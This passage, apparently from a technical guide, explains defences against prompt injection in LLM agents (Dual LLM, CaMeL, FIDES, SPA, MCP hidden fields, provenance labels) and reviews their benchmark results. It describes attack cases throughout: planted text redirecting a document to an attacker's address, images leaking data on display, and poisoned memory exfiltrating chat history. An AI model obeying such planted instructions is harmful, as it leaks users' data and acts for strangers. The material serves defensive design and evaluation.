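The filters and sandboxes described so far protect browsers, terminals and servers, but not the *planner*, the model that decides which tools to call. In the office assistant, the planner may still obey an instruction in the supplier's email, even if the reply later appears in a secure frame. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software show the employee a summary of the email while the planner sees neither the email nor the summary.

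### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The planner takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools, so an attacker who takes it over controls only what it writes. A controller passes material between them.

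Willison's example is the request "Summarize my latest email":

1. The controller gives the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
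6. The planner writes a reply made up of a short introduction and the name `$VAR2`.
7. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays the result to the user.

`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are *opaque references*. The planner can put them in a reply or pass them to a tool, but it can't read the text they stand for. This resembles a parameterised query, with the hidden text as the value supplied separately from the query.

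Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the reply is exactly one of those categories and pass it to the planner. The office assistant's planner could then receive the label "order change" rather than "invoice" for an email. For free text from the quarantined model, the controller must still give the planner only a name, even after another model has processed the text, because a planted instruction can survive a rewrite.

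The argument for this design depends on three premises: a planner can't follow instructions in text it never receives, the controller never passes the text to the planner, and displaying the text has no effect beyond the screen.

### Text the planner never receives

A model can't follow an instruction that isn't in its input. If the planner never reads an untrusted result, an attacker who controls that result can't influence which tools the planner calls, but can still influence the values those tools receive.

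*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example of an attack that can succeed even though the planner never reads the planted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the example as a flaw in the original pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The planner makes a sensible plan: find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address and the name, then fetch the document and send it. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the planner then sends the document there.

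A planted instruction can also spoil a result that only the user sees. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The planner is also shielded only from untrusted text that arrives through tools. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the chat, the planner reads it directly.

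### Following a value through a program

CaMeL, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, deals with the problem of Bob's address. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted text arrives. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send a reminder, the program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract an email address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.

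A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The address came from the email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a small function that receives the requested tool, its arguments and the records of where those arguments came from, and allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, fetching an email is always allowed, but sending one requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't on the user's list of known contacts, the system can ask the user to approve it.

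CaMeL makes the software act on the possibility that a stranger chose the address, which is enough to stop it from silently sending the document. CaMeL doesn't check whether the address belongs to Bob, and somebody still has to decide which recipients count as trusted.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The planner receives the user's request but none of the documents, so a company could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller quarantined model on its own computers. The planner's provider would then never receive the employee's email.

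Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants carry out everyday tasks while reading data with planted instructions. They say it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies.

Planning in advance also makes tool outputs harder to handle. An ordinary assistant can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that agents did reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output to the instructions. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time job, which is probably true for a fixed set of tools but less so for an assistant whose users connect new ones every week.

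### Keeping the text out of the planner's prompt

The controller is ordinary software, so developers can test whether it keeps untrusted text from the planner and fix it if it doesn't. Willison's main worry in 2023 was that they would fail to do this, because the pattern makes an assistant more complicated and a single mistake in a new feature could pass untrusted text to the planner and waste all the other work.

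A developer can easily expose the summary to the planner through the conversation history. The user's screen shows the full summary, so the developer might save the reply as displayed. When the user asks another question, the controller would then add that reply, including the summary, to the planner's prompt. To prevent this, the controller needs to save the planner's version of the reply, which contains only `$VAR2`.

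Some designs deliberately let the planning model read some untrusted text. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES that normally receives names in place of untrusted values but can request the values themselves. They compared it on AgentDojo with an ordinary planner that read everything and a strict one that could not read any untrusted values. All three used OpenAI's GPT-4o without checks on tool calls. They counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary planner, 21 against FIDES and none against the strict planner.

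The strict planner's result supports Willison's argument, because hiding all untrusted text from the planner stopped every attack on the planner's actions without any further defence. The 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because nothing prevented the planner from opening an untrusted value and then continuing as usual. A system that lets its planner read untrusted text therefore needs to restrict what the planner can do afterwards.

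### What the display can send out

FIDES checks its policies just before each tool call. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, so FIDES does not check them. In EchoLeak, displaying a reply caused the damage, so this default is unsafe if the page loads outside images.

Keeping the text away from the planner doesn't prevent such a leak. How much can leak depends on what the quarantined model reads at once. If it summarises a single email from a stranger, an image address in the summary can reveal little to the stranger beyond the fact that someone asked for a summary. But if it summarises the employee's three latest emails together, and one contains a planted instruction, the summary could include an image address containing the contents of the other two. The browser would then send out that data when the controller displays `$VAR2`, even though the planner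 worked correctly and every tool call was legitimate.

Willison anticipated this in 2023, proposing that a model which might mix untrusted content with private data should generate no outbound links or images. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues later wrote that an agent's output should not create risks downstream, such as links that leak data (summarised in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

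In their experiments, Costa and colleagues guarded against the same danger in outgoing emails and chat messages by treating any untrusted link as a violation of the confidentiality rule. FIDES doesn't check the final reply to the user this way unless the operator turns that check on, an option the researchers say is available when the default isn't appropriate.

Displaying the stored value is therefore harmless only if the developer makes it so, for instance by showing the value as plain text or by blocking outside images and links. The controller has the exact start and end positions of the untrusted text, so it can apply either measure to that text alone and keep the formatting of the planner's own words. An assistant in which one model writes the whole reply can't separate the untrusted text from the rest in this way.

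Reading each document separately also helps. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns, an agent looks for this month's invoices by giving each file to a separate sub-agent, which answers only whether the file is relevant. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be included among the invoices, but they can't affect the answers about other files or copy those files' contents.

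None of this stops the text from misleading the reader. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant recommend a place the attacker chose. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't protect against it, because the attack neither changes the planner's actions nor leaks private data. But FIDES records that the text is untrusted, so the application could label it on the screen or refuse to show it.

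### Hiding only what would lower trust

In Willison's example, the planner receives nothing from the email, not even the date. Withholding everything is safe but often unnecessary. FIDES labels each piece of data, and the conversation itself, as trusted or untrusted. If a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it under a name; otherwise it passes the result directly to the planner.

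The check applies to each field separately. In a list of bank payments, for example, the planner may read the amounts and dates, which come from the bank, but only a name that stands for the description, which the payer wrote. The planner can then add up the payments or find the largest without using the quarantined model.

If the planner opens an untrusted value, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks all later calls to sensitive tools such as bank transfers. This rule is simple to enforce, but it can prevent an assistant from finishing its work. *APPA* (2026) describes agents that get stuck this way because the untrusted label spreads and is never removed. It proposes letting the agent inspect untrusted data in a confined side branch, which does not change the main conversation's label.

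FIDES stops private data from flowing directly to the wrong people, but the planner's choices can still reveal information about that data. If an assistant sends a public message only when a confidential report contains bad news, anyone who sees the message learns something about the report. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean blocking almost every outward action after the planner had used confidential data.

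### Answers with a limited size

Willison's exception for fixed categories lets a planner use information from untrusted text without reading the text. FIDES extends this to other types of answer. The planner sends the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer, such as yes or no. *Constrained decoding* then restricts the quarantined model's output to that type. FIDES records the type along with the trust label, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence a sensitive action but block free text from doing so.

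An answer chosen from *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, where one bit is enough to distinguish between two possibilities. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight carries at most 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | About 1.6 bits |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
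| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 100 | About 6.6 bits |
| Date with a four-digit year | About 3.65 million | About 22 bits |
| 30 characters, using only small letters and underscores | 27³⁰ | About 143 bits |
| Free text | Unlimited | No fixed limit |

An attacker can't fit a persuasive instruction into 3 bits, especially when the controller has fixed the eight answers in advance. The 30-character row comes from a proposal by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues for coding agents. A quarantined model would convert untrusted documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. Willison doubts that this is safe, because a name of that length can itself read as a command. The table supports his doubt, since even a short length limit leaves an enormous number of possible messages.

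Several later systems limit the answers a quarantined model can give. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. A separate model with no access to the project or the network reads each report and indicates whether it describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and converts every other reply, including an error or a timeout, to "unclear". *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) restricts answers to approved data types but lets the planner send the quarantined model anything. *SPA* (2026) also gives its quarantined model no tools and requires its replies to follow a fixed format.

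The number of bits in an answer limits how much an attacker can tell the planner, but not how much harm a false answer can do. If the planner asks whether an invoice matches an order, one wrong bit could release a large payment. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions can together carry up to 10 bits, or 1,024 combinations, but the label in FIDES records the type of answer, not the number of questions. The attacker can't turn these answers into a sentence, because the planner chose the questions. Even so, a policy that accepts one untrusted yes-or-no answer for booking a meeting room may need to be stricter for a bank transfer.

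Limited answers also discard most of what the quarantined model read. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such a system has to compress everything the quarantined agent has seen into the restricted form that the planner is allowed to receive. An employee who asks why a supplier is unhappy won't learn much from one of eight categories. The quarantined model can still write a full explanation for the employee, but the planner can't use it to decide what to do next.

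### Tasks that depend on what the text says

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same series of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the stored data contained. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, and so is sending a summary of them if a quarantined model writes it. In both cases, the planner can choose every step in advance and refer to the contents by name.

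In a *data-dependent* task, the right steps depend on the contents. One of Costa and colleagues' examples asks the assistant to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. FIDES can do this with very little exposure:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which stay hidden.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request.
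3. The planner reads that one-bit answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden value.
5. The planner creates the event with that value.

An attacker can cause a false event to be created and choose its date and participants, but can't make the planner call another tool. The planner could also have the quarantined model select from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

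The request "Do what is on my to-do list" is harder to handle. A list of actions works if the developer foresaw every kind of task, but people write all kinds of things on their to-do lists. For tasks the developer didn't foresee, the planner has to read the entries and act on them, because the user asked it to follow the text. If only the user can add entries, the text is trusted and FIDES would show it to the planner. If colleagues or other applications can add entries too, the planner can't do everything on the list and also be sure that it is obeying only the user.

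The share of such tasks varies widely. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of those in Slack, a workplace chat application. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that tasks of this kind are common in practice but that most defences can't support them. *Twin Agent* similarly points out that planning everything in advance suits software engineering poorly, because a programmer has to keep looking at results and changing course.

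*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) is more optimistic. It applies a CaMeL-style design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next step would seem to depend on what the screen shows. The planner instead writes one long plan in advance, with checks for different possible situations. The paper reports that this approach is workable and would probably improve with better planning models, but it still names data dependency as the main limit. It also says that many tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, are vague and don't really depend on the data, so good scores there are weak evidence about tasks that do.

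When an answer has to be free text, such as the full name of a contributor to a software project, a person can review it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), a web agent normally receives only numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. If the agent reports that it can't finish the task with these, the system shows the user the agent's question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer. The user can approve, reject or edit the answer before the agent reads it. This seems reasonable for an occasional name, but tiresome for a to-do list with twenty entries.

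### What the FIDES evaluation measured

Costa and colleagues tested their planners on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, which are set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The table gives the number of successful attacks with GPT-4o, excluding those the researchers judged not to be real, and the share of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. The percentages are averages of the four environments.

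| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| Strict hiding, with checks | 0 | 46% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% | 61% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. Hiding text selectively therefore greatly reduces the number of tasks lost to strict policies, but with o1 the fully protected system still completed only 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant with no protection. The paper's abstract omits this 23-point gap, and its introduction reports a loss of only 6.3%, which comes from comparing the two planners with their policy checks off.

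A better model can recover only some of the lost tasks. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored values or made unnecessary tool calls that lowered the conversation's trust level. o1 did better, raising FIDES' score in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But the policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as reading an untrusted file and then making a payment requested in it.

The strict planner's 46% score with GPT-4o is misleading, because only about 21% of the tasks can be done without reading any untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that the planner sometimes guessed. In one task it had to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing any payment descriptions, and it correctly picked the only payment made on 1 January. It passed other tasks because the right result was to do nothing, or because the benchmark's scoring was incomplete. Outside a benchmark, such guessing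 is a practical problem because the user may not notice that the assistant never read the relevant information.

The figure of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers examined such cases by hand and excluded attempts that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed only the text of a reply. Each exclusion is defensible, but the last makes sense only if a misleading reply isn't a security failure.

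The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no such list of attacks and has to guess which fields an outsider might control. If the operator wrongly labels a field as trusted, the planner would read any text an attacker planted there.

The policies in the experiment checked whether the planner had chosen the tool in a trusted conversation, not where the tool's arguments came from. The call to send Bob's document would have passed that check, so FIDES as tested would have sent it to the attacker's address. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that requires a trusted recipient, as CaMeL does, but the table doesn't show how much that rule would lower completion rates. The tested version also left out constrained decoding, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so the argument for limited answers rests on the arithmetic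 rather than on these results.

### Results for the interface only

A developer who wants to build something like this in 2026 will probably connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the assistant's maker usually doesn't control from end to end. MCP Apps, the extension for interactive interfaces, lets a tool send a result to the interface and keep it from the model. A tool result has three data fields. For each, the table compares the rule in MCP's draft documentation with ChatGPT's behaviour as described in OpenAI's *Reference*.

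| Field | Who receives it under MCP's rule | Who receives it in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | Model and interface | Model and interface |
| `structuredContent` | Interface, and the model only if `content` is empty | Model and interface |
| `_meta` | Interface only | Interface only |

A mail tool could put the supplier's email in `_meta` and the words "one email found" in `content`. The interface would show the email, while the model would receive only those words. The interface can also fetch data through tools that the model can't call. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* recommends this approach for large files.

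The documentation presents these fields mainly as a way to keep bulky data out of the model's prompt, and they fall short of the Dual LLM pattern. Each tool's developer decides what goes in each field, so the assistant's maker must rely on every developer to put strangers' text in the hidden one. The hidden field alone also doesn't provide a name like `$VAR1` that the model can use to pass the email to another tool, or a policy that checks where the email goes.

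The interface can also send the hidden text back to the model. *MCP Apps Patterns* shows developers how to add a full transcript to the model's context and then post a message asking for the key points. This is useful if the user trusts everyone in the transcript, but it exposes the planning model to untrusted text if a stranger spoke in the meeting.

A server can also mark content as intended for the user, the assistant or both, but the mark alone doesn't keep user-only content from the model. Model Context Protocol's *mcp types* describes this `audience` mark as an optional annotation that the receiving application can use to decide how to use or display the content. An application that ignores the mark and gives everything to the model still follows the protocol.

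Support for the hidden field is uneven too. On Cursor's user forum, a developer reported that version 3.27.12 of Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, removed `_meta` before the result reached the interface. The developer's charts and tables worked in Claude's desktop application but could not appear in Cursor. This failure doesn't expose anything to the model. Moving the data to `structuredContent` is the obvious workaround and would make the charts appear in Cursor, but it would also expose the data to the model in ChatGPT.

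## Storing outputs with a record of where they came from

Hiding a supplier's email from the planner protects the planner only until the email's text reaches it another way. The office assistant also saves replies and notes, and a later question may bring one of them back into a prompt. *Re-entry* is the return of stored or displayed output to a model's input. If a saved note contains an instruction planted in the email, the model may follow it weeks later, when the user has forgotten the email and is asking about something else.

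Karunanidhi (2026) points out in *Utility Under Attack* that an attack on an application without memory has to succeed within a single request. If the application has memory, the planted text only has to reach the store and turn up in a later search.

Output can return to a model by several routes. Chat history is the quickest, because the controller usually adds earlier turns to each new prompt. An agent's long-term memory holds notes or summaries that the controller loads into later conversations. A search index may return a model-written report, and a database lookup may return a model-drafted ticket or comment. An attacker can sometimes store malicious text without having a model write it. In the forged-request scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed, the victim's browser writes directly to the assistant's memory, so a filter on the model's input at that moment would have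 nothing to examine.

### Two cases of poisoned memory

*Memory poisoning* means planting text in an assistant's memory so that it affects later conversations. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates it on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents. The researchers built a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages, then turned on Amazon's memory feature with its default prompts. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

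In the demonstration, a user gave the assistant the address of a web page that an attacker had prepared. Hidden text on the page targeted the model that writes the summaries, so the assistant's reply looked normal to the user. The attacker's instructions then became part of the summary. In later sessions, the assistant followed them and sent the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

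The summarising model had read a stranger's web page along with the user's words, and the service put its summary among the instructions that the agent is supposed to trust most. Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent this by turning on its Guardrails filter with the setting for prompt attacks, which the researchers had left off. The filter may well catch this page, but if another page gets past it, the summary will still go among those trusted instructions.

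Microsoft (2026) found companies trying something similar on real users. Over 60 days, it collected 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a link opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, some of them in health and finance, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

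These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. But this kind of attack was possible in at least one major product until recently. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2026 let a crafted link run a prompt without the user's consent, and its effects included lasting changes to Copilot's memory.

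### False statements that look like true ones

One defence is to filter text before saving it. Karunanidhi tested this with LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long chat histories, by adding false statements in ordinary language. One entry gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. The false entries made up only 1.2% of the stored text, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

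The memory system's four-stage filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false entries. These entries contained no instructions, and a filter can't detect a wrong number of playlists without the correct number to compare it with. In the experiment, the attacker was assumed to know the user's questions in advance and could phrase the entries to match, which is more realistic for a customer-service assistant than for a private diary.

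*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that, without a defence, poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Sanitising the memories reduced the overall rate to 27%. Poison did more damage when it arrived through tool results or other agents than through the user's input, which is a reason to record the channel each memory came through.

Storing less would help protect the system, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories aggressively improves performance on long tasks, as well as giving attackers more opportunities.

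### Labels for trust and confidentiality

A *provenance label* is attached to a value and records how far the value can be trusted and who may see it. The controller assigns the label according to how the value arrived, so the user's words get a trusted label even if the user is mistaken. This makes labels easy to assign, but they can't be used to detect false statements.

Costa and colleagues define both parts of the label as sets of people. The confidentiality part lists everyone who may read the value, and the trust part lists everyone who may have contributed to it. When a program or model combines two values, *a* and *b*, the result gets these sets:

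- readers = readers of *a* ∩ readers of *b*, meaning only people who may read both
- writers = writers of *a* ∪ writers of *b*, meaning anyone who may have written either

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare a private sales report with the results of a public web search.

| Value | Who may read it | Who may have written it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | Finance staff | Finance staff | Private and trusted |
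| Search result | Anyone | Anyone | Public and untrusted |
| Comparison | Finance staff | Anyone | Private and untrusted |

The comparison may contain sales figures, so the assistant should not post it publicly. A stranger may also have influenced it, so the assistant should not use it to decide where a payment goes. Both restrictions apply whether or not the search result was malicious.

Combining values can only keep a label the same or make it stricter, even when a model does the combining. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the combined label of everything in the model's prompt. After a long conversation, nearly every reply may be labelled private and untrusted. They mention a less strict method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which works out which messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. The new reply can have a less restrictive label and is of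 comparable quality.

### Summaries and lost sources

Under this rule, a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted. Memory systems often lose track of this, because the model rewords the email and the system stores the summary as the assistant's own note. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that recommends a particular workflow, which a summarising model then records as the user's own. The summary leaves out any suspicious wording and any mention of the web page.

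Xu and colleagues had small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, write memories without being told to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. When the memories came from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of these models, attacks led to an unauthorised action in 93% of synthetic cases and 49% of the AgentDojo cases. A filter for prompt injections did not change either figure.

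Xu and colleagues store the label outside the text, where the summarising model can't alter it. Before each action, software compares the action's risk with the labels of the memories that support it. A memory from a web page is enough to justify reading another page, but a purchase needs a confirmation that the application recorded when the user gave it. The words "user confirmed" in a memory have no effect. No unauthorised high-risk action passed this check in the main tests. This is good evidence for the rule, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forged or wrong labels would break the protection.

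*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other ways untrusted text can gain trust. A trusted tool may repeat a stranger's text, making the text seem to come from the tool. An attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm each other. In Louck's tests on eight models, existing types of defence let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised a value's origin.

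In Louck's design, the system fixes a value's origin when it writes the value. Every later summary or tool result inherits the least trusted origin among its inputs. The design allows *endorsement*, which means raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. For a supplier's new bank account, the check might require the company's own register and the bank to agree. Two copies of the same web page wouldn't count. The user can instead approve the specific action.

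A computer checked this design in a small mathematical model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. It examined all 3,270 states the system could reach and found none in which an untrusted value caused a consequential action without endorsement or the user's approval. When Louck removed the rule that a value's origin is fixed when it is written, the checker found a violation. Louck uses a further argument, partly worked out by hand, to extend the result towards larger systems.

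The proof assumes that the original label is correct. That assumption can fail with the "Summarize with AI" links, which put the company's words in the box where the user normally types. A system that trusts everything in that box would save those words as the user's own preference. To avoid this, the application has to distinguish text supplied by a link from text the user typed.

Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models that write memories recorded permissions the user had never given, even in ordinary use. The paper is about *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's input. Its check on risky actions uses the user's complete messages in their original order, because a summary may omit a limit the user set.

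### How SPA stores and reuses a result

Girrens and Wang, at the University of South Florida, combine labels with hidden values in *SPA*, a system they published in August 2026. Like CaMeL, it has a planner that writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It adds a store that lets later requests reuse earlier results. For each result, SPA stores three things:

- the value, such as the text of an invoice
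- the label, with separate levels for trust and confidentiality
- a description, which gives the format of the data, what it represents, why the planner wanted it and which request produced it

When the user makes another request, the planner receives only the descriptions. If one looks relevant, the planner adds a step to retrieve the value. The controller later carries out this step and restores the value with its original label.

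In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks on Monday for an invoice from Acme and wants to keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a planted instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the assistant to pay it. The planner reads only the description, so it never receives the instruction and can write a sensible plan that retrieves the invoice and passes the account to the payment tool. But the account still has its untrusted label from Monday and the payment tool requires trusted input, so SPA rejects the plan before any step runs, as it would even if the invoice were genuine.

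SPA can check the whole plan in advance because plans are written in a very small language. A plan can only retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. The language has no arithmetic or user-written functions, so ordinary software can work out the label of every value before the plan runs.

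The check covers decisions as well as data. If an untrusted email determines whether the assistant cancels an order, the cancellation counts as untrusted even when the order number came from the user. SPA blocks some leaks through such decisions that FIDES allows, but it loses more functionality as a result. SPA also gives the planner only one attempt at each request, because repeated attempts, guided by the reasons for each rejection, might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check.

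SPA applies a separate rule when it displays a result. It compares each item's label with the limits for the screen, replaces any forbidden item with a redaction mark and shows the rest. An employee who is allowed to see only four of the five figures in a reply still gets those four. If the same violation involved a tool, SPA would reject the whole plan.

Girrens and Wang chose the milder rule partly because displaying text doesn't itself cause an outside effect. EchoLeak showed that this depends on the page. The page still has to block outside images, because SPA's labels don't detect them. The operator also has to choose the screen's trust limit carefully, because if only trusted items may appear, the employee can't read a summary of a supplier's email.

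### Writing descriptions without reading the result

The planner reads the descriptions, so a stranger's words in a description would bring back the problem the hidden store is meant to solve. In SPA, the planner writes each description as part of its plan, before any tool's output could reach it, using the user's request, the list of tools and earlier descriptions. For the office assistant, a description might read "delivery date from the supplier's latest email". Using the email's subject line as the description would be unsafe, as would having a model write the description after reading the email.

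With this precaution, a description records what the planner expected to find. If the supplier's latest email was about a product recall, the description would still mention a delivery date, and a later planner would have no way to know that the store held something more urgent.

The planner's inputs can also be untrustworthy. SPA treats the user's request as trusted, so text the user pasted from a stranger could influence a description. Tool names and instructions come from the tool's developer, who could use them to mislead the planner.

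SPA has an optional mode for the second problem. A model first invents the tools that the request seems to need, without seeing the installed ones, and the planner writes a plan that uses the invented tools. Software then tries to match each one to an installed tool. In about three quarters of test runs, it found no suitable match and SPA stopped, so the mode isn't yet practical.

### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDojo-MQ

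AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, starts each task with an empty memory. To test storage, Girrens and Wang created AgentDojo-MQ (for "multi-query"). They divided each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. In one example, the user asks the assistant to find a networking event in the calendar and then asks for the invitees' email addresses. The researchers decided by hand which results each step needed. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, and the researchers reviewed them.

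Both the planner and the quarantined model were gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each configuration had 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one. The attacker planted instructions in tool results and knew which tools would achieve the attacker's goal. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Configuration | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo-MQ tasks | AgentDojo-MQ attacks |
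|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values visible, labels not enforced | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Stored values hidden, labels not enforced | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Stored values hidden, labels enforced | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool list also hidden, labels not enforced | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Tool list also hidden, labels enforced | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

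Hiding stored values from the planner lowered task completion by only 3.4 percentage points on average. In banking, the planner completed 56% of tasks with values hidden and 81% with them visible, but in travel it completed 70% with values hidden and 50% with them visible. Each of these differences amounts to only four tasks, and two of the failures in travel were badly formatted plans. During attacks, the planner completed 60.0% of tasks with values hidden and 66.8% with them visible, a wider gap than the 3.4-point average.

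Enforcing the labels reduced task completion far more, from 62.5% to 35.3% on AgentDojo-MQ. SPA stopped about 45% of runs because a plan failed the label check. Most of the rejected plans passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted input. People often want this, for example when they ask an assistant to pay a bill or invite the people named in an email. These averages give extra weight to the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 attack runs, but counting every task equally gives a similar fall, from 60.8% to 33.0%.

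A larger model would probably write better plans, but it couldn't complete a task the rules forbid. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields (as FIDES does), setting separate requirements for each tool input, and allowing limited endorsement after an explicit check. SPA currently has no endorsement.

The planner was good at finding stored results from their descriptions. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without enforcement and 89.9% with it. These figures leave out cases in which the earlier request failed to store anything. Counting those as misses lowers the rates to 80.1% and 73.4%, which are closer to what a user would experience.

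The attack results are much weaker evidence about storage. Even with stored values visible and no enforcement, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, or about six of the 949 runs, compared with about three when values were hidden. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack "only weakly exercises delayed memory poisoning", because it was designed to work through tool results in the current request. The experiment therefore shows that hiding values has little downside, but not how much it protects against an instruction that is stored and takes effect later. *MemoryDojo* (2026) is better suited to measuring that protection, since it lets the poison enter memory during one session and measures its effects in later ones.

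Clearer evidence shows that labels can stop a harmful action. In the single-request test without enforcement, four attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. Three caused unauthorised transfers and one changed a password. The attacker's text had passed through the quarantined model, whose answer then went to a sensitive tool. Enforcement blocked all four attacks. On AgentDojo-MQ, the 0.2% attack success rate that remained with enforcement seems to be a scoring error, because AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans.

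In the rows with a hidden tool list, no attacks succeeded, but most plans never ran, which is why attack rates need a completion rate beside them. In the banking environment, the system scored 31% on tasks without executing anything successfully, because five tasks started in their correct final state.

### Ranking search results by origin

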